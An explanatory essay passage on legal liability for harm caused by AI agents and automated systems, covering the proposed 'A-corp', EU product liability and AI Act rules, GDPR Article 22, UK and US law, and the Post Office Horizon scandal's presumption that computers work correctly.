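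Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every action would need a digital certificate linking it to the A-corp and so to its owners. The agents would need the A-corp's money and computing power to achieve anything, so they would have reason to avoid expensive lawsuits and to share control only with agents that had the same goals.

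The certificate is the more convincing half because it resembles the log that a benefits office needs anyway and doesn't depend on how agents respond to penalties. The other half is a prediction about agents that manage resources over long periods, and there is little evidence for it yet. An A-corp might also have too little money to compensate its victims, particularly now that some insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies. Its owners would be liable only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, so a company like Air Canada might escape liability for its chatbot's errors.

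Other scholars think the law does not need to give AI systems their own legal status. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. These persons have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act with no such person behind it, and legal personhood would not supply one. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), propose that courts decide case by case whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and then attribute that conduct to the people and companies responsible.

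### What the rules require now

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985, which did not mention software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* explains that companies that develop AI systems count as manufacturers, but free, open-source software supplied outside any business is exempt.

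The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured patient would not have to show that the maker was careless, but she would still have to prove the defect. That is hard if she cannot examine the system, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology is too complex for her to prove her case but a defect is likely, the court can presume one. The maker also remains liable for defects caused by its own updates. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

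The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan, where customers bear the losses an AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses their money. A family that wrongly lost its food aid could not claim under the directive either. The directive may also not help people harmed by a system that its developer is still testing, because that system has not reached the market.

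The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents, some of them during testing, have since revived the idea. Members of the European Parliament disagree about it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports one Green member's remark that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

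The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anything goes wrong. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including decisions about eligibility for essential public benefits. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. This does not guarantee that they will catch many errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider has to declare. The Act therefore demands more evidence before use, but neither article sets a maximum error rate or requires the system to perform better than a person.

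The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system that breaks a legal safety requirement is easier to prove defective, but because of the delay, injured people will not be able to rely on these requirements for the first year or more of the new product liability rules.

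Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In most of these cases the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. An organisation can't always avoid the rule by having someone sign the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score was itself such a decision if lenders relied heavily on it.

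The United Kingdom relaxed its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, although stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for human intervention. This approach relies on appeal, whereas the EU starts from a stricter standard for machines and allows exceptions.

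The United States has no general federal AI liability law, so most cases depend on state law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That would cover some harm during testing that Europe's product rules may miss. The draft has one Republican backer.

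### When courts trusted the computer

Courts can also make the opposite mistake and hold a computer to a lower standard than the people accused on its evidence. The Post Office in Britain relies on subpostmasters, who run local branches and had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. From 1999 it moved the accounts onto a computer system called Horizon, which had faults that made it record shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, accused subpostmasters of taking the money, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them.

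Under section 69 of a 1984 Act, anyone who relied on a computer's records in an English court had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", the Law Gazette reports. Parliament repealed it in 1999. Since then, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

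The Post Office had supported the change, telling the commission that the old requirements were "far too strict" and could hamper prosecutions, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. Before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year. Computer Weekly puts the later increase at 766%, which would mean about 52 a year. In December 2019 subpostmasters won a High Court case establishing that computer errors had caused shortfalls the Post Office had blamed on them.

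According to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. But a subpostmaster had only her own accounts, while the Post Office and its supplier had the records of Horizon's faults. The best evidence of a shared fault was that other branches had the same trouble, yet the Post Office told many subpostmasters that no other branch did.

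The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability. Suppose that in a given year the software is correct for 99% of 10,000 branches and reports false shortfalls at the other 100. If 50 subpostmasters really steal, two-thirds of the reported shortfalls are false. A court that convicts because the software is usually right will convict twice as many innocent people as guilty ones.

Bringing back section 69 would cause difficulties too. The government fears that the section would now cover text messages and emails, which are used in a great many prosecutions. It would rather limit reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, and exclude what a device merely records, such as a photograph.

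In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Under her amendment, courts could still have accepted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said that France, Germany and India were all stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still functioned. He had the impression that the minister meant to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts work, instead of a new law. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law without it on 29 April, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

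The presumption fits AI especially poorly. An accounting program that reports a nonexistent shortfall has malfunctioned, but a model that wrongly flags one honest claimant in 20 may be working exactly as its makers expect. Proof that the model was "operating correctly" is therefore almost no help in deciding whether a particular claimant committed fraud. Before convicting her, a court would need to know how often the model's flags have been wrong in cases like hers, and what other evidence there is.
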